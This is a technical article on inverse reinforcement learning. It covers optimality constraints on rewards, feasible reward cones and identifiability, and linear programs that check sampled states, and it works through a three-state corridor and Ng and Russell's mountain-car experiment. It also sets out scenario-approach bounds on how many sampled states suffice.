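# Inverse reinforcement learning with finitely many checked states or a distribution over states: what is lost and what is gained

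## What must a reward satisfy for an expert's policy to be optimal in every state?

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of observing someone who already does a task well and inferring which reward function their behaviour would maximise. A reward function assigns a number to each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible over time. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) gives the example of a car that has to merge into a congested freeway. If a program can estimate how drivers weigh speed against safety from recordings of them on entry ramps, nobody needs to specify that trade-off by hand. Researchers call the observed agent the expert and, in the simplest version of the problem, assume that the expert behaves optimally.

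*Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) shows that, for a finite number of states, the rewards that make a given policy optimal are exactly the solutions of a set of linear inequalities, one for each state and each action the expert does not take there. With infinitely many states, there are infinitely many inequalities, so a method can check only some of them or an average over them. How much information this loses depends on how far the full set would narrow down the reward, and even the full set leaves many rewards possible.

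### States, actions and values

The usual model of the expert's situation is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state and picks an action. The state and action determine the probabilities of the next state, regardless of how the agent reached the current one. P_a(s, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. With n states, these probabilities form an n-by-n table P_a for each action, and each row sums to one.

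A reward function R gives a number R(s) for each state. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less: a reward one step ahead counts γ times its size, a reward two steps ahead γ² times, and so on. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. Its value V(s) is the discounted total reward that an agent can expect when it starts in s and follows the policy from then on. Values therefore obey a simple recursion: V(s) equals R(s) plus γ times the expected value of the next state. A policy is optimal from every state if no other policy has a higher value anywhere. (It is a weaker demand that the policy be best only from the states where behaviour begins.)

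A corridor of three states is enough to illustrate all of this. The action "right" moves the agent from state 1 to 2 and from 2 to 3, and leaves it in place in state 3. The action "left" moves the agent from state 3 to 2 and from 2 to 1, and leaves it in place in state 1. The discount factor is 0.5. The expert always goes right, and the rewards R1, R2 and R3 are unknown.

From state 3 the expert collects R3 at every step for ever, which adds up to R3 + 0.5R3 + 0.25R3 + … = 2R3. From state 2 it collects R2 and then, at half weight, everything that state 3 is worth. State 1 works the same way, one step further back. So

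V(3) = 2R3
V(2) = R2 + 0.5 · 2R3 = R2 + R3
V(1) = R1 + 0.5 · (R2 + R3) = R1 + 0.5R2 + 0.5R3

### The optimality condition

An expert's policy is optimal if, in every state, taking a different action once and then returning to the policy would not increase the expected discounted reward. This test avoids comparing the policy with every other policy. If no single deviation increases the reward in any state, no finite series of deviations does either, because we can replace the last deviation with the expert's action without loss, then the one before it, until none remains. The same holds for endless series, because discounting makes the effect of distant steps negligible.

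The return from taking action a in state s and then following the expert is R(s) plus γ times the expected value of the next state under a. Because the reward depends only on the state, R(s) is the same whichever action the agent takes, so it drops out of the comparison; and γ, being positive, divides out. Oh, in the lecture slides *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out this step in a few lines. What remains is a comparison of next states. Relabel the actions so that the expert's action has the name a1 in every state. The policy is then optimal from every state exactly when

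P_a1 V ≥ P_a V for every other action a,

where V is the column of the expert's values and the inequality holds row by row, one row per state.

This still contains V, which depends on the unknown reward. The recursion for the values removes it. In matrix form the recursion reads V = R + γP_a1 V, and solving for V gives V = (I − γP_a1)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The inverse always exists when γ is below one, since it equals the sum I + γP_a1 + γ²P_a1² + …. Each of its rows has a plain meaning: the row for state s lists how often, in discounted terms, an expert who starts in s will be in each state. In the corridor the rows are (1, 0.5, 0.5), (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 2), the same coefficients that appeared in the values above. Putting the two formulas together yields Ng and Russell's condition:

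(P_a1 − P_a)(I − γP_a1)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

Everything to the left of R comes from the environment and the expert's policy, which are both assumed known in the basic version of the problem. With n states and k actions, the condition consists of n(k − 1) linear inequalities in the n unknown rewards. Each inequality is an optimality constraint requiring the expert's action in one state to be at least as good as one particular alternative action.

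The weak inequality makes the expert's policy optimal but allows ties, and a tie in even one state gives a second optimal policy. Komanduru and Honorio (2019) note in *On the Correctness and Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the expert's policy is the only optimal one if every inequality is strict. The margin in a state is the amount by which the value of the expert's action exceeds that of the best other action. It is positive where the inequality is strict, zero where there is a tie, and negative where the inequality is violated.

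The corridor has a single rival action, so each state has one constraint, and its margin is the value of the state to which "right" leads minus the value of the state to which "left" leads:

m1 = V(2) − V(1) = 0.5R2 + 0.5R3 − R1
m2 = V(3) − V(1) = 1.5R3 − 0.5R2 − R1
m3 = V(3) − V(2) = R3 − R2

These margins compare the values of next states. The advantage in total return at the moment of choice is γ = 1/2 times the margin, so it has the same sign. A few example rewards illustrate the formulas.

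| Reward (R1, R2, R3) | m1 | m2 | m3 | Always going right is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | the only optimal policy |
| (1, 0, 3) | 0.5 | 3.5 | 3 | the only optimal policy |
| (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | optimal, with a tie in state 3 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | optimal, like every other policy |
| (0, 1, 0) | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 | not optimal |

Under the reward (1, 0, 3), state 2 has a lower reward than state 1, but the expert passes through it to reach state 3. Seeing someone enter a state is therefore no evidence that the state itself is rewarding. Under (0, 1, 0), the expert's only real mistake is going right in state 3 instead of turning back towards state 2. The margin in state 2 is also negative, but only because the expert keeps going right afterwards and so stays in state 3. If the agent turned back from state 3, going right from state 2 would be as good as going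 left.

The three margins also satisfy m2 = m1 + m3 for any rewards, so the constraint in state 2 holds whenever the constraints in states 1 and 3 hold.

Some policies are optimal in every state only if all states have the same reward. Suppose an expert goes right in states 1 and 3 but left in state 2. The constraints are V(2) ≥ V(1), V(1) ≥ V(3) and V(3) ≥ V(2), where V now denotes this policy's values. Together they force all three values to be equal, which happens only when all three rewards are equal. Such behaviour therefore refutes the assumption that the expert is optimal, unless the expert is indifferent between all the states.

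### Half-spaces and the cone of feasible rewards

When there are many states, a separate unknown reward for each is too much to estimate, and with a continuum of states it is not even a finite list of numbers. The standard remedy is to build the reward from d features, known functions φ_1, …, φ_d of the state, such as a car's speed or its distance from the kerb:

R(s) = w_1φ_1(s) + … + w_dφ_d(s).

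Only the d weights are unknown. Values inherit this form, because the discounted total of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the discounted totals. If μ(s) is the list of discounted feature totals that the expert expects to collect from s onwards, then V(s) = w · μ(s), where the dot stands for multiplying entry by entry and adding up. The optimality constraint for state s and rival action a becomes

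w · (E[μ(s′) after a1] − E[μ(s′) after a]) ≥ 0,

with E for the expectation over the next state s′. The bracket is a fixed vector of d numbers. The weights that satisfy the inequality are those on one side of a flat surface through the origin at right angles to that vector: a half-space. Each pair of a state and a rival action contributes one, and the weights that lie in all of them make up the feasible set from every state.

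Brown and Niekum, in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), call this intersection the behavioural equivalence class of the policy. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses it to measure ambiguity. The smaller the volume of the region that satisfies the constraints, the more the data narrow down the reward. The corridor fits the same scheme with three features, each equal to one in its own state and zero elsewhere. The weights are then R1, R2 and R3.

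An intersection of half-spaces through the origin is a convex cone, so it contains every positive multiple of its members and the sum of any two. Komanduru and Honorio use this to sort problems into three cases: no nonzero reward satisfies the constraints, the only nonzero rewards that do so leave some tie, or some reward makes the expert strictly best. Their description of the first case needs a correction, because a constant reward always satisfies the constraints when each state has its own reward. The entries of every constraint vector then sum to zero, as in (−1, 0.5, 0.5) for state 1 of the corridor. The classification is correct if constant rewards are excluded, and the right-left-right expert above then belongs to the first case.

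The choice of features can also leave only the zero reward in the cone. Suppose the only feature in the corridor is "being in state 2", with weight w. The reward is then (0, w, 0) and its margins are 0.5w, −0.5w and −w, so only w = 0 satisfies the constraints. The expert may still be optimal for its true reward, but that reward can't be expressed with this feature.

The same derivation works for a continuous state space, but it gives infinitely many half-spaces in the d-dimensional space of weights. Their intersection is still a convex cone, but its boundary may be curved. For example, suppose there is a circle of decision states, one for each angle θ. In each state, the expert's action leads to a place with features (cos θ, sin θ, 1), where the agent stays forever, and the rival action leads to a place where all features are zero. The constraints are then w_1 cos θ + w_2 sin θ + w_3 ≥ 0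 for every θ, and the weights that satisfy all of them form the round cone w_3 ≥ √(w_1² + w_2²). Any finite selection of angles gives a cone with flat faces that is slightly too large.

*Reward Compatibility* (2025) shows that no method can efficiently estimate the feasible set when the state space is large, even if it is finite and the transition probabilities have a linear structure.

### What complete checking leaves open

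If the expert is optimal, the true reward is in the feasible set. So are the zero reward, under which every policy is optimal, and any constant reward c, which makes every state worth c/(1 − γ) and every margin zero. Requiring strict inequalities excludes these, but rewards arbitrarily close to zero still qualify, as Vaidyanath points out in the walk-through *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the corridor, for example, the reward (0, 0, 0.001) gives three positive margins. Ng and Russell therefore chose among the feasible rewards by maximising the sum of the margins over all states minus a penalty on the size of the rewards, so the result depends as much on this rule as on the expert.

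The scale of the reward is also undetermined, because doubling all rewards doubles all margins and changes no decision. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that multiplying a state reward by a positive number and adding a constant leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment on the same states. They regard this ambiguity as a matter of units and remove it by subtracting the smallest reward and dividing by the range, so that (1, 2, 3, 4) becomes (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1). Fixing the scale alone does not rule out constant rewards. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, require rewards to be non-negative and sum to one, but they warn that a solver may still return the constant reward, which meets that requirement.

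If the reward can depend on the action or the next state, potential shaping gives further freedom in choosing it. It assigns any number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the discounted sum along any path, the added terms cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which no action can change. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) showed in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations* that shaping preserves the optimal policy, and that any other addition can change it in some environment.

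This can change the rewards drastically without changing the optimal policy. If the corridor starts with the reward (0, 0, 1) and Φ is 4 in state 2 and 0 elsewhere, going left from state 3 now gives an immediate reward of 3, while staying there gives 1. Going right is still the only optimal policy, because every action out of state 2 now gives −4.

If the reward may depend only on the state, most of this freedom disappears. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) notes that a constant potential is always still allowed in a discounted problem without terminal states. In the corridor, only a constant potential is allowed. State 1 can lead to 1 or 2, and state 2 can lead to 1 or 3, so the added term is independent of the successor only if all three states have the same potential. Shaping then only adds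 a constant to the reward.

Setting aside constants and scale does not finish the matter. Subtract R1 from all three corridor rewards, so that state 1 has reward zero. The constraints reduce to R3 ≥ R2 and R3 ≥ −R2. Any solution other than zero has a positive R3, and rescaling turns it into

(0, x, 1) with x anywhere from −1 to 1.

The margins in states 1, 2 and 3 are 0.5(1 + x), 1.5 − 0.5x and 1 − x. "Always right" is the only optimal policy for every x strictly between −1 and 1, while x = −1 produces a tie in state 1 and x = 1 produces a tie in state 3. Even when the expert's policy is fully known and checked in every state, we therefore cannot tell whether state 2 is better or worse than state 1. Amin and Singh call this experimental unidentifiability, because observing the same agent in other environments can reduce it, though it cannot reduce the ambiguity from the choice of units.

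Any x inside the interval is good enough for making a machine act like the expert in the same corridor, but not for finding out what the expert prefers. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) is written mainly with the second use in mind.

An expert who sometimes errs would reveal more than a perfectly optimal one, whose choices give only the signs of the margins. If the expert picks better actions more often, following a known formula, the action frequencies also carry information about the size of the margins. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves for one such model, with continuous states allowed, that the reward is determined except for potential shaping and changes in places the expert has no chance of reaching. In the corridor, with state rewards, frequencies from all three states would determine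 x.

Rewards with x outside the interval are wrong in a different way. At x = 2 the reward is (0, 2, 1) and the margins are 1.5, 0.5 and −1, so the expert would do better to go left in state 3. At x = −2 the margins are −0.5, 2.5 and 3, so the expert would do better to stay in state 1. Each of these rewards violates only one constraint, in one state, so a method that skips that state will accept it.

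## How can a finite sample of states stand in for infinitely many constraints?

Ng and Russell's method for large state spaces checks the optimality constraints only in a finite sample of states and considers only rewards that a fixed list of features can express. These approximations turn the search for a reward into a linear program, which maximises a weighted sum of unknown numbers subject to linear inequalities. Standard software can solve linear programs with many thousands of unknowns.

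The method takes the expert's whole policy and the transition probabilities as given. It also assumes a routine that computes or approximates the value of that policy for any reward. (Ng and Russell have a separate method for an expert known only from recorded trajectories.)

### From features to a linear program

On a continuous state space, a reward can be any function. In a review of the paper, Juneja (2020) notes that the most general solution would need the calculus of variations. Writing the reward as a weighted sum of features avoids this, because only the weights w_1, …, w_d are unknown.

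The method first computes the expert's value for each feature as if that feature were the entire reward. The expert's value under any candidate reward is then the weighted sum of these values. In the corridor, with one feature marking each state, the values for each feature are as follows.

| Feature | Value from state 1 | Value from state 2 | Value from state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "in state 1" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
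| "in state 2" | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| "in state 3" | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

The expert's policy does not depend on the weights, so d evaluations are enough for the whole search, which saves considerable computation. Kamoutsi, Schmitt-Förster and colleagues (2024) point out in *Randomized algorithms and PAC bounds for inverse reinforcement learning in continuous spaces* that most methods for recovering a reward either handle only finite problems or repeatedly call a reinforcement learning solver, and that each call is computationally demanding when the state space is continuous.

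Next, the method samples the checked set S0. For each checked state and rival action, it computes a constraint vector by comparing expected next-state values, one feature at a time. In state 1 of the corridor, subtracting the first column of the table from the second gives −1, 0.5 and 0.5. For any choice of weights, the margin m(s) in a checked state s is the smallest lead of the expert's action over a rival.

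The last step is to choose the weights that

maximise the sum of p(m(s)) over all s in S0, with −1 ≤ w_i ≤ 1 for every i,

where p(x) = x for x ≥ 0 and p(x) = 2x for x < 0.

A violation thus lowers the sum by twice as much as an equally large positive margin raises it. If the weights had no limits, scaling them up could increase the sum without bound.

Juneja asks how this can be a linear program when the objective has a minimum inside a maximum. The answer is to give each checked state an extra unknown t(s) and maximise the sum of these. For each rival action, with x as the amount by which the expert's action beats it, the program requires t(s) ≤ x and t(s) ≤ 2x. The first inequality is the stricter one when x is positive, and the second when x is negative. Because the program makes each t(s) as large as the inequalities permit, t(s) ends up equal to p(m(s)). (This works only because violations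 count for at least as much as positive margins. If they counted for less, the problem would stop being convex.)

With k actions, the program has d + |S0| unknowns and 2(k − 1)|S0| inequalities, besides the bounds on the weights. Neither number depends on the total number of states. Because the program is convex, a solver also cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best. Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) value Ng and Russell's formulation for this reason, and restate it so that CVXPY, a general-purpose modelling language for convex optimisation, can handle it directly. Most later approaches solve non-convex problems, which is a drawback where results must be robust and reproducible.

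### Restricting rewards and dropping constraints

Kamoutsi and colleagues, who build a related program for continuous states and actions, call the restriction to features a tightening and the selection of finitely many constraints a relaxation. The restriction can exclude the true reward, and checking more states can't then restore it. Dropping constraints can't exclude any reward, but it can admit wrong ones.

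Suppose the method requires non-negative margins throughout S0 instead of only penalizing negative ones. A reward that makes the expert optimal from every state has no negative margin in any state, so it passes whichever states S0 contains. Adding states to S0 can therefore remove wrong rewards but never a correct one. A negative margin in one checked state is enough to refute a reward, but a reward that passes every check may still have a negative margin in an unchecked state.

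The argument needs exact margins. Under the reward (0, 1, 1), for instance, the expert is optimal but has a tie in state 3, so the margin there is zero. If the expert's values come from simulation, a small error can make that margin look negative and lead us to reject a correct reward.

The corridor shows how a wrong reward can pass the check. If S0 contains only state 1, the reward (0, 1, −0.5) passes because its margin there is 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · (−0.5) − 0 = 0.25. But its margins in states 2 and 3 are −1.25 and −1.5. Under this reward, the expert passes through state 2, the only state with a positive reward, and then stays forever in state 3, which has the lowest reward.

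The expert is not optimal even from state 1, where the constraint holds. Always going right from there has value 0.25, while moving back and forth between states 1 and 2 has value 2/3. The constraint in state 1 does not detect this because it compares going right immediately with waiting one step and then going right, and both lead to state 3.

In the corridor, half of the reward directions that pass the test in state 1 are false passes of this kind. If we subtract R1 from all three rewards, the test requires only R2 + R3 ≥ 0, which holds for half of all directions in the plane of R2 and R3. The full set of constraints requires R3 ≥ R2 and R3 ≥ −R2, which holds for only a quarter of them.

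Maximising the margin does not reliably stop the program from returning a reward under which the expert is suboptimal in an unchecked state. With the three features in the table and S0 = {1}, the program returns (−1, 1, 1), under which the expert happens to be optimal, with a tie in state 3. It fails if the features are instead A, which equals 2 in state 2 and zero elsewhere, and B, which equals 1 in state 3 and zero elsewhere. If the true reward is (0, 0, 1), weights of 0 on A and 1 on B express it exactly, and its margin in state 1 is 0.5. But the program sets both weights to 1 and returns (0, 2, 1), because that raises the margin in state 1 to 1.5. Under this reward, the margin in the unchecked state 3 is −1.

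Fewer features would have prevented this. If "in state 3" is the only feature, every candidate has the form (0, 0, w), with margins 0.5w, 1.5w and w. All three have the same sign, so checking state 1 is enough for the whole corridor. Each additional feature makes it more likely that the features can express the true reward, but it also gives the program another way to fit the checked states while failing in the others.

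### Why violations carry a price

If the only rewards built from the features that make the expert optimal are trivial ones, such as zero, then enforcing every constraint yields nothing useful. Fischer, in a paper also called *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, writes as though this always happens when the reward is a linear combination of features. It does happen with the feature "in state 2", which leaves only the zero reward, but not with the feature "in state 3".

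The penalty lets the program return a compromise. If "in state 2" is the only feature and S0 contains all three states, w = 1 gives margins of 0.5, −0.5 and −1, for a score of 0.5 − 1 − 2 = −2.5. Setting w = −1 reverses the signs of the margins and raises the score to −1 + 0.5 + 1 = 0.5, so the program returns the reward (0, −1, 0). This reward explains why the expert stays in state 3, but not why it leaves state 1, since it must then pass through state 2, where the reward is −1.

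In the lecture slides *Learning From Observing Behavior*, Parr (2024) describes the soft penalty more generally as a precaution in case the expert's optimality is infeasible. That also covers experts who make mistakes. No choice of features would help with the expert who goes right in states 1 and 3 but left in state 2, because only constant rewards make that behaviour optimal.

With this flexibility, the program may now select a wrong reward over every correct one, even if it checks every state and the features can express the true reward. The table gives an example, again using features A and B, in which S0 contains all three states. It compares the true reward with two others that these features can express.

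| Reward | m1 | m2 | m3 | Sum after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 1), the true reward | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 3 |
| (0, −1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| (0, −2, 1) | −0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 4.5 |

The program returns (0, −2, 1), the best-scoring reward within the bounds. Under this reward the expert collects −0.5 from state 1, whereas staying there would collect 0. Hard constraints would have led to (0, −1, 1) instead, under which the expert is optimal. That isn't the true reward either, since hard constraints keep the true reward among the candidates but don't ensure that the program selects it.

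Weighting violations by a factor of 2 is a heuristic choice, and here the factor is too low. Once R2 falls below −1, each further unit of decrease lowers the margin in state 1 by 0.5 and raises the other two margins by 1.5 in total, so the program chooses the wrong reward unless the factor is at least 3. For any program of this kind, some finite factor is large enough to enforce the constraints whenever a reward can satisfy them. But the same factor may be useless in another case. If "in state 2" is the only feature, any factor above 3 makes the program return the zero reward. A user can avoid choosing a factor by imposing hard constraints first, and using the penalty only if they leave only trivial rewards.

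Kamoutsi and colleagues penalize violations in a way that is easier to interpret. They work with costs, but in terms of rewards, they solve for a reward, a value function and the smallest allowance ε that satisfy two conditions. First, no action's yield, meaning its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, may exceed the proposed value of its state by more than ε. Second, the yields of the expert's actions may fall short of the proposed values by at most ε in discounted total. The zero reward would meet both conditions with ε = 0, so a further constraint requires the gaps between proposed value and yield, summed over all states and actions, to equal 1.

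If the conditions hold everywhere, the expert's return from the starting distribution is within ε(2 − γ)/(1 − γ) of the best possible. This bound is 3ε for the corridor's discount factor of 0.5 and 101ε for a discount factor of 0.99. Ng and Russell's sum gives no comparable bound, because a large violation in one state can be offset by positive margins in many others.

Kamoutsi and colleagues' analysis also bounds the error from poorly chosen features. The smallest ε is at most a constant times the sum of two distances: from the true reward to the nearest reward the features can express, and from the true value function to the nearest value function the program allows. The second distance arises because the program gives the value function its own features, so ε may have to be positive even when the reward features can express the true reward exactly. This error does not occur in Ng and Russell's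 method, where the reward weights determine the values, but computing the values approximately introduces other errors.

### The mountain-car experiment

Ng and Russell tried the method on the mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car has to reach the top of a hill in as few steps as possible. The state is the car's position and velocity, both continuous, and the car can accelerate left, accelerate right or do neither. The true reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the goal.

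*IRL Experiment on Mountain Car*, a project page, describes an experiment that built the candidate rewards from 26 equally spaced, bell-shaped (Gaussian) functions of position. The reward did not depend directly on velocity, but the values did, since a fast car and a slow car at the same position can expect different future rewards. The experiment divided the state space into a grid of 120 by 120 cells to model the car's movement, and ran the linear program on 5,000 states with the penalty factor of 2.

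With two rival actions per state, checking 5,000 states gives 10,000 optimality constraints, while checking all 14,400 grid cells would give 28,800. If the program uses an extra unknown for each checked state, the 5,000-state version has 5,026 unknowns and 20,000 inequalities, plus the bounds on the 26 weights. Checking every cell and giving each its own reward would require 28,800 unknowns and 57,600 inequalities.

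The features save even more work before the program starts. A separate reward for each cell requires a table of more than 200 million entries, recording how often the expert visits each cell from each other cell. The 26 features require only 26 values per cell, or 374,400 in all.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Experiments*, Shaz-5's code repository reproducing the paper's experiments, reports that a reward built from 26 such functions of position captures the structure of the true reward. The test is therefore whether the recovered curve has a similar shape to the true one, since the bounds on the weights determine its height. Good agreement is encouraging because a sample of constraints would also have admitted rewards of other shapes. But the features suited this problem, since the true reward depends only on position.

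In most applications nobody knows the true reward, so this comparison is impossible. One can still compute the margins in states outside S0, or find the best policy for the recovered reward and see where it differs from the expert's. In the corridor, either test would rule out (0, 1, −0.5).

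## How many randomly sampled states are enough?

If a method checks randomly drawn states, the number it needs depends on how many feature weights it has to choose, not on how many states exist. With 26 weights, the 5,000 states of the mountain-car experiment are enough to conclude, with 99.9% confidence, that a suitably chosen reward fails in fewer than one state in a hundred. Limiting how badly it fails in the worst state takes many more samples, because the number required grows exponentially with the dimension of the state space.

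The theory comes from engineering design, where a structure or controller must satisfy its constraints for every value of some uncertain quantity. In *Uncertain convex programs*, Calafiore and Campi (2004) proposed drawing N values at random and enforcing only the constraints for those values, which they call the scenario approach. In inverse reinforcement learning, the uncertain quantity is the state.

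The approach requires a convex program, in which any mixture of two admissible solutions is also admissible. It also requires hard constraints, so Ng and Russell's penalised sum does not qualify, but a close relative does:

maximise t, subject to m(s) ≥ t for every s in S0 and −1 ≤ w_i ≤ 1 for every i.

This program maximizes the smallest margin in the checked set. It has n = d + 1 unknowns, the d weights and t. Setting every weight to zero gives t = 0, so the best t is never negative. A state fails if its margin is below t, so every state with a negative margin fails.

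### Why at most n samples matter

Suppose that in the corridor R1 is fixed at 0, R2 and R3 may each lie anywhere between −1 and 1, and S0 contains all three states. The program returns (0, 1/3, 1), with margins 2/3, 4/3 and 2/3. Dropping the constraint in state 1 would change the solution to (0, −1, 1), and dropping the one in state 3 would change it to (0, 1, 1). Dropping the one in state 2 would leave the solution the same. Calafiore and Campi call a constraint a support constraint if dropping it improves the solution, so the corridor program has two, in states 1 and 3.

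A convex program with n unknowns has at most n support constraints, however many constraints it has in total. To see why, suppose there were n + 1. Dropping any one of them would allow a better solution that breaks only the dropped constraint. Move each of these n + 1 better solutions straight towards the original optimum until all have the same objective value, still slightly better than the optimum's. They now lie in a flat space of n − 1 dimensions. By Radon's theorem, any n + 1 points in such a space split into two groups whose convex hulls overlap. (Four points in a plane, for example, either form a quadrilateral whose diagonals cross or include one point inside the triangle of the others.)

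A point in the overlap is a mixture of the points in either group. At most one of the n + 1 points breaks any given constraint. Every point in at least one group therefore satisfies that constraint, so the mixture does too. This means the mixture satisfies all the constraints and has a better objective value than the optimum, which is impossible. Calafiore and Campi reach the same conclusion by a longer geometric argument.

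This limits how often a solution fails in states outside the sample. Draw N + 1 states, set one aside and solve the program with the other N. If the state set aside fails, adding its constraint would change the solution, so it is one of the support constraints of the program with all N + 1 states. There are at most n of those, and each state is equally likely to be the one set aside. On average over samples, the share of failing states is therefore at most

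n / (N + 1).

This argument does not depend on the size or dimension of the state space, or on the shape of the sampling distribution ρ, provided that the share of failing states is also measured under ρ. A failing state with little weight under ρ adds little to that share.

An average leaves room for unlucky samples. Four years later Campi and Garatti, in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs*, proved that the probability of drawing a sample whose solution fails in more than a share η of all states is at most

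the sum over i from 0 to n − 1 of C(N, i) η^i (1 − η)^(N − i),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items out of N. This is also the probability of fewer than n successes in N independent trials, each of which succeeds with probability η.

The formula is easy to check when there is a single unknown. If the program only has to find the largest t that is no greater than any sampled margin, the answer is the smallest sampled margin. More than a fraction η of all states have margins below this t only if all N draws missed the fraction η of states with the lowest margins, which happens with probability (1 − η)^N.

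For larger n, Campi and Garatti first treat problems that always have exactly n support constraints. They show that, with only n samples, the failing share is at most α with probability α^n. For those n samples to determine the solution of the whole program, the other N − n samples must all avoid the failing states, which has probability (1 − α)^(N − n). There are C(N, n) ways to choose the n samples, so the probability of a failing share above η is

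C(N, n) ∫ (1 − α)^(N − n) nα^(n − 1) dα, with α running from η to 1.

Integrating this by parts repeatedly gives the sum. For problems with fewer support constraints, the sum is an upper bound. If several solutions are optimal, the result still holds when we choose the one with the smallest norm.

### The mountain car with 5,000 samples

The mountain-car features give 26 weights, so the max-min program has n = 27 unknowns. With N = 5,000 independent draws, the sum equals 0.001 when η is about 0.92%, so we can be 99.9% confident that the margin is below t in at most 0.92% of states. If the draws are uniform over the grid of 14,400 cells, that is about 132 cells. The average share is at most 27/5,001, or 0.54%.

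η depends more on the number of features than on the confidence level. Raising the confidence from 99.9% to 99.9999% with the same sample only increases η to about 1.2%. With one feature instead of 26, the program would have two unknowns, and η would fall to about 0.18%. Halving η takes about twice as many samples.

Before Campi and Garatti's result, guarantees of this kind required far larger samples. Calafiore and Campi applied Markov's inequality to their average, which gives N ≥ n/(ηδ) − 1 for a chance of failure δ. For η = 1% and δ = 0.001, that is 2.7 million samples, compared with about 4,600 from Campi and Garatti's exact sum.

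Kamoutsi and colleagues use a closed formula from the same literature to avoid solving the sum for N:

N ≥ (2/η) ln(1/δ) + 2n + (2n/η) ln(2/η).

For 5,000 samples and 27 unknowns, it gives η ≈ 4.4%, almost five times the exact figure of 0.92%, and it would require about 33,000 samples to reach that figure. *Randomized Methods for Design of Uncertain Systems* (2013) gives a tighter explicit formula, but a computer can quickly solve the sum directly for a problem of this size.

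The program's solution can meet the guarantee without being informative. In a continuous state space, an expert who switches from one action to another is indifferent at the switching point if the values of the next states vary continuously there. No reward then has a positive smallest margin over all states. As the sample grows, t shrinks towards zero, and the advantage of the program's answer over the zero reward gets smaller.

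### Why the penalised sum is different

Ng and Russell's linear program adds an unknown for each sampled state, so it always has more unknowns than samples. Campi and Garatti's sum then equals 1, which guarantees nothing. Eliminating the extra unknowns leaves 26, but the samples then appear in the objective, where each one can shift the solution, so the argument about support constraints no longer applies. The solution may also have negative margins in the sampled states, so there is no reason to expect few negative margins elsewhere.

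A user of the penalised sum can still test its result on fresh states. Calafiore and Campi recommend this for any solution, because the test involves no optimisation and can therefore use a large sample. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 38,000 fresh draws are enough to estimate the share of violations to within one percentage point with 99.9% confidence. If there are no violations in 688 draws, the user can conclude with the same confidence that the share is below 1%. The fresh draws have to be independent of those that produced the reward.

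Another solution is an older theorem that covers every reward that passes the sampled checks, however the method chose it. The theorem comes from planning, where the reward is known and the task is to find good behaviour. One planning approach writes the unknown value function as a weighted sum of K features and minimises a weighted total of the values. The constraints require the value of each state to be at least the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, for every action. There is one constraint for each pair of state and action, which is too many to list for a large problem. *On Constraint Sampling in the Linear Programming Approach to Approximate Dynamic Programming* (De Farias and Van Roy, 2004) proposed imposing only a random sample of them.

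Their first theorem applies to any linear constraints on K unknowns that some solution satisfies. If the number of sampled constraints is at least

(4/η) (K ln(12/η) + ln(2/δ)),

then with probability at least 1 − δ, every set of weights that satisfies the sample satisfies all but a share η of the constraints. If the penalised sum happens to return a reward with no negative margin in the sample, the theorem therefore covers it. The price for covering all such rewards at once is a larger sample. The table compares the bounds for 27 unknowns and 99.9% confidence. (De Farias and Van Roy count each pair of a state and a rival action separately.)

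| Bound | Share guaranteed by 5,000 samples | Samples needed for 0.92% |
|---|---|---|
| Calafiore and Campi, via Markov's inequality | none | 2.9 million |
| De Farias and Van Roy, for all solutions that pass | 11% | 87,500 |
| Closed formula used by Kamoutsi and colleagues | 4.4% | 33,000 |
| Campi and Garatti | 0.92% | 5,000 |

Violating only a small share of the constraints does not guarantee a good plan, so de Farias and Van Roy prove a second theorem, which shows that sampling adds at most a chosen fraction of the size of the optimal values to the full program's error in the values. In their example of a network of queues, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of queues, but the required sample grows only about quadratically.

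This theorem assumes that the samples come from a distribution based on the states that an optimal policy visits. De Farias and Van Roy call this a major weakness because a planner does not know the optimal policy in advance. Inverse reinforcement learning starts with an expert who is assumed to follow an optimal policy, and Kamoutsi and colleagues mention sampling the states that the expert visits as a topic for future research.

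### From few violations to small violations

A reward can be badly wrong even if the states where it fails are rarely sampled. In the corridor with features A and B, checking only state 1 led to the wrong reward (0, 2, 1), and the max-min program makes the same mistake. Suppose ρ gives state 1 a probability of 99.8% and the other two states 0.1% each. A sample of 500 draws then has a 37% chance of containing only state 1 and producing this reward. The states where it fails have a total probability of 0.2%, so this does not contradict the scenario bound. But its margin is −1 in state 3, where the expert ends up and stays for ever.

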